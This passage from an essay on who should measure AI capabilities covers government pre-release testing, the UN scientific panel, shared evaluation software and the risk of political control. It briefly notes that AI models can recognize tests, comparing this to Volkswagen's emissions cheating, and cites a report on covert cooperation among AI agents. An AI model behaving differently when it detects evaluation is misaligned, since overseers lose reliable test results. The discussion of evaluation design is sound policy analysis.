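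The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. The US government also examines models before release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of concerns about their hacking abilities. Customers could not have obtained that kind of access, and few outside trackers could have.

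The public learns much less from these assessments than the government does. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of leading models and decided not to release it. Secrecy may keep developers from preparing for the tests and attackers from learning dangerous details, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

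Official testers may still depend on the trackers' tools. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that METR released Hawk, its software for running very large-scale tests, and that at least one government unit uses it. Sharing software saves money and makes results easier to compare, but a fault in Hawk could affect both METR's figures and the official ones.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the science of AI without prescribing policy, according to CADE, and the panel's mandate excludes military uses. The panel has promised briefs on particular subjects and an annual report in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Like the IPCC, the panel reviews other people's work, but it has to draw on Epoch, METR and the AI Index, whereas the IPCC can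 use a monitoring network that governments support.

Bengio and colleagues write that there is still no "single, comprehensive, and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities". Official testing has grown quickly since 2023, but a journalist who wants this month's trend has to use a private tracker.

### Legal powers and political control

The best argument for public measurement is that a government can compel companies to provide data. The UN panel observes that government experts mainly see the test results developers choose to share. That has begun to change in Europe, where the Commission can now demand documents and test general-purpose models itself. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the safety report.

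Such powers could also fix a weakness in Epoch's work. Nobody keeps a set of training runs with certified compute. A regulator that obtained the true compute totals for ten models could publish some of the older totals once they no longer mattered commercially, and Epoch could test its methods against them.

A public body can also offer permanent posts and keep a dull series of measurements going after donors lose interest. NOAA did this for half a century. But governments would struggle to match AI companies' pay, and the recent attempts to close NOAA's laboratory show that a public budget isn't always safer than a grant.

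The main argument on the other side is political control. The American Institute of Physics describes how researchers advised politicians in the 1960s, and how the early Reagan administration later tried to suppress research that might produce unwelcome advice. A government could similarly want its own country's AI companies to appear to be leading, or the risks of AI to look small before an election. In 2025, Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Governments can clearly change what such a body is for, though the new names don't prove that anyone changed a result.

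Other laboratories could expose a false carbon dioxide trend. But if a government agency tested an unreleased AI model in secret and announced that the model was safe, outsiders could neither repeat the test nor see what the agency had left out.

Companies also have a stronger reason to game a measurement when it has legal force. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* compares AI testing with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's software detected official emissions tests and changed how the cars ran. AI models can sometimes recognize a test without being told to. The article recommends using several evaluators with different incentives, and having every major test expire on a set date unless a review finds that it still works.

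Giving tests expiry dates would help keep their results reliable, but it would make a long record harder to maintain. An official AI series would have to replace its tests regularly and run the old and new ones side by side for a while.

Having several evaluators would also protect against political control. Whittlestone and Clark's plan would leave the main data in government hands, so one hostile minister could stop the series. At Mauna Loa, a university and a government agency each kept their own series. A government that wants AI figures to outlast its term could pay for an official series and also give an outside tracker a long grant, without any control over what the tracker publishes.
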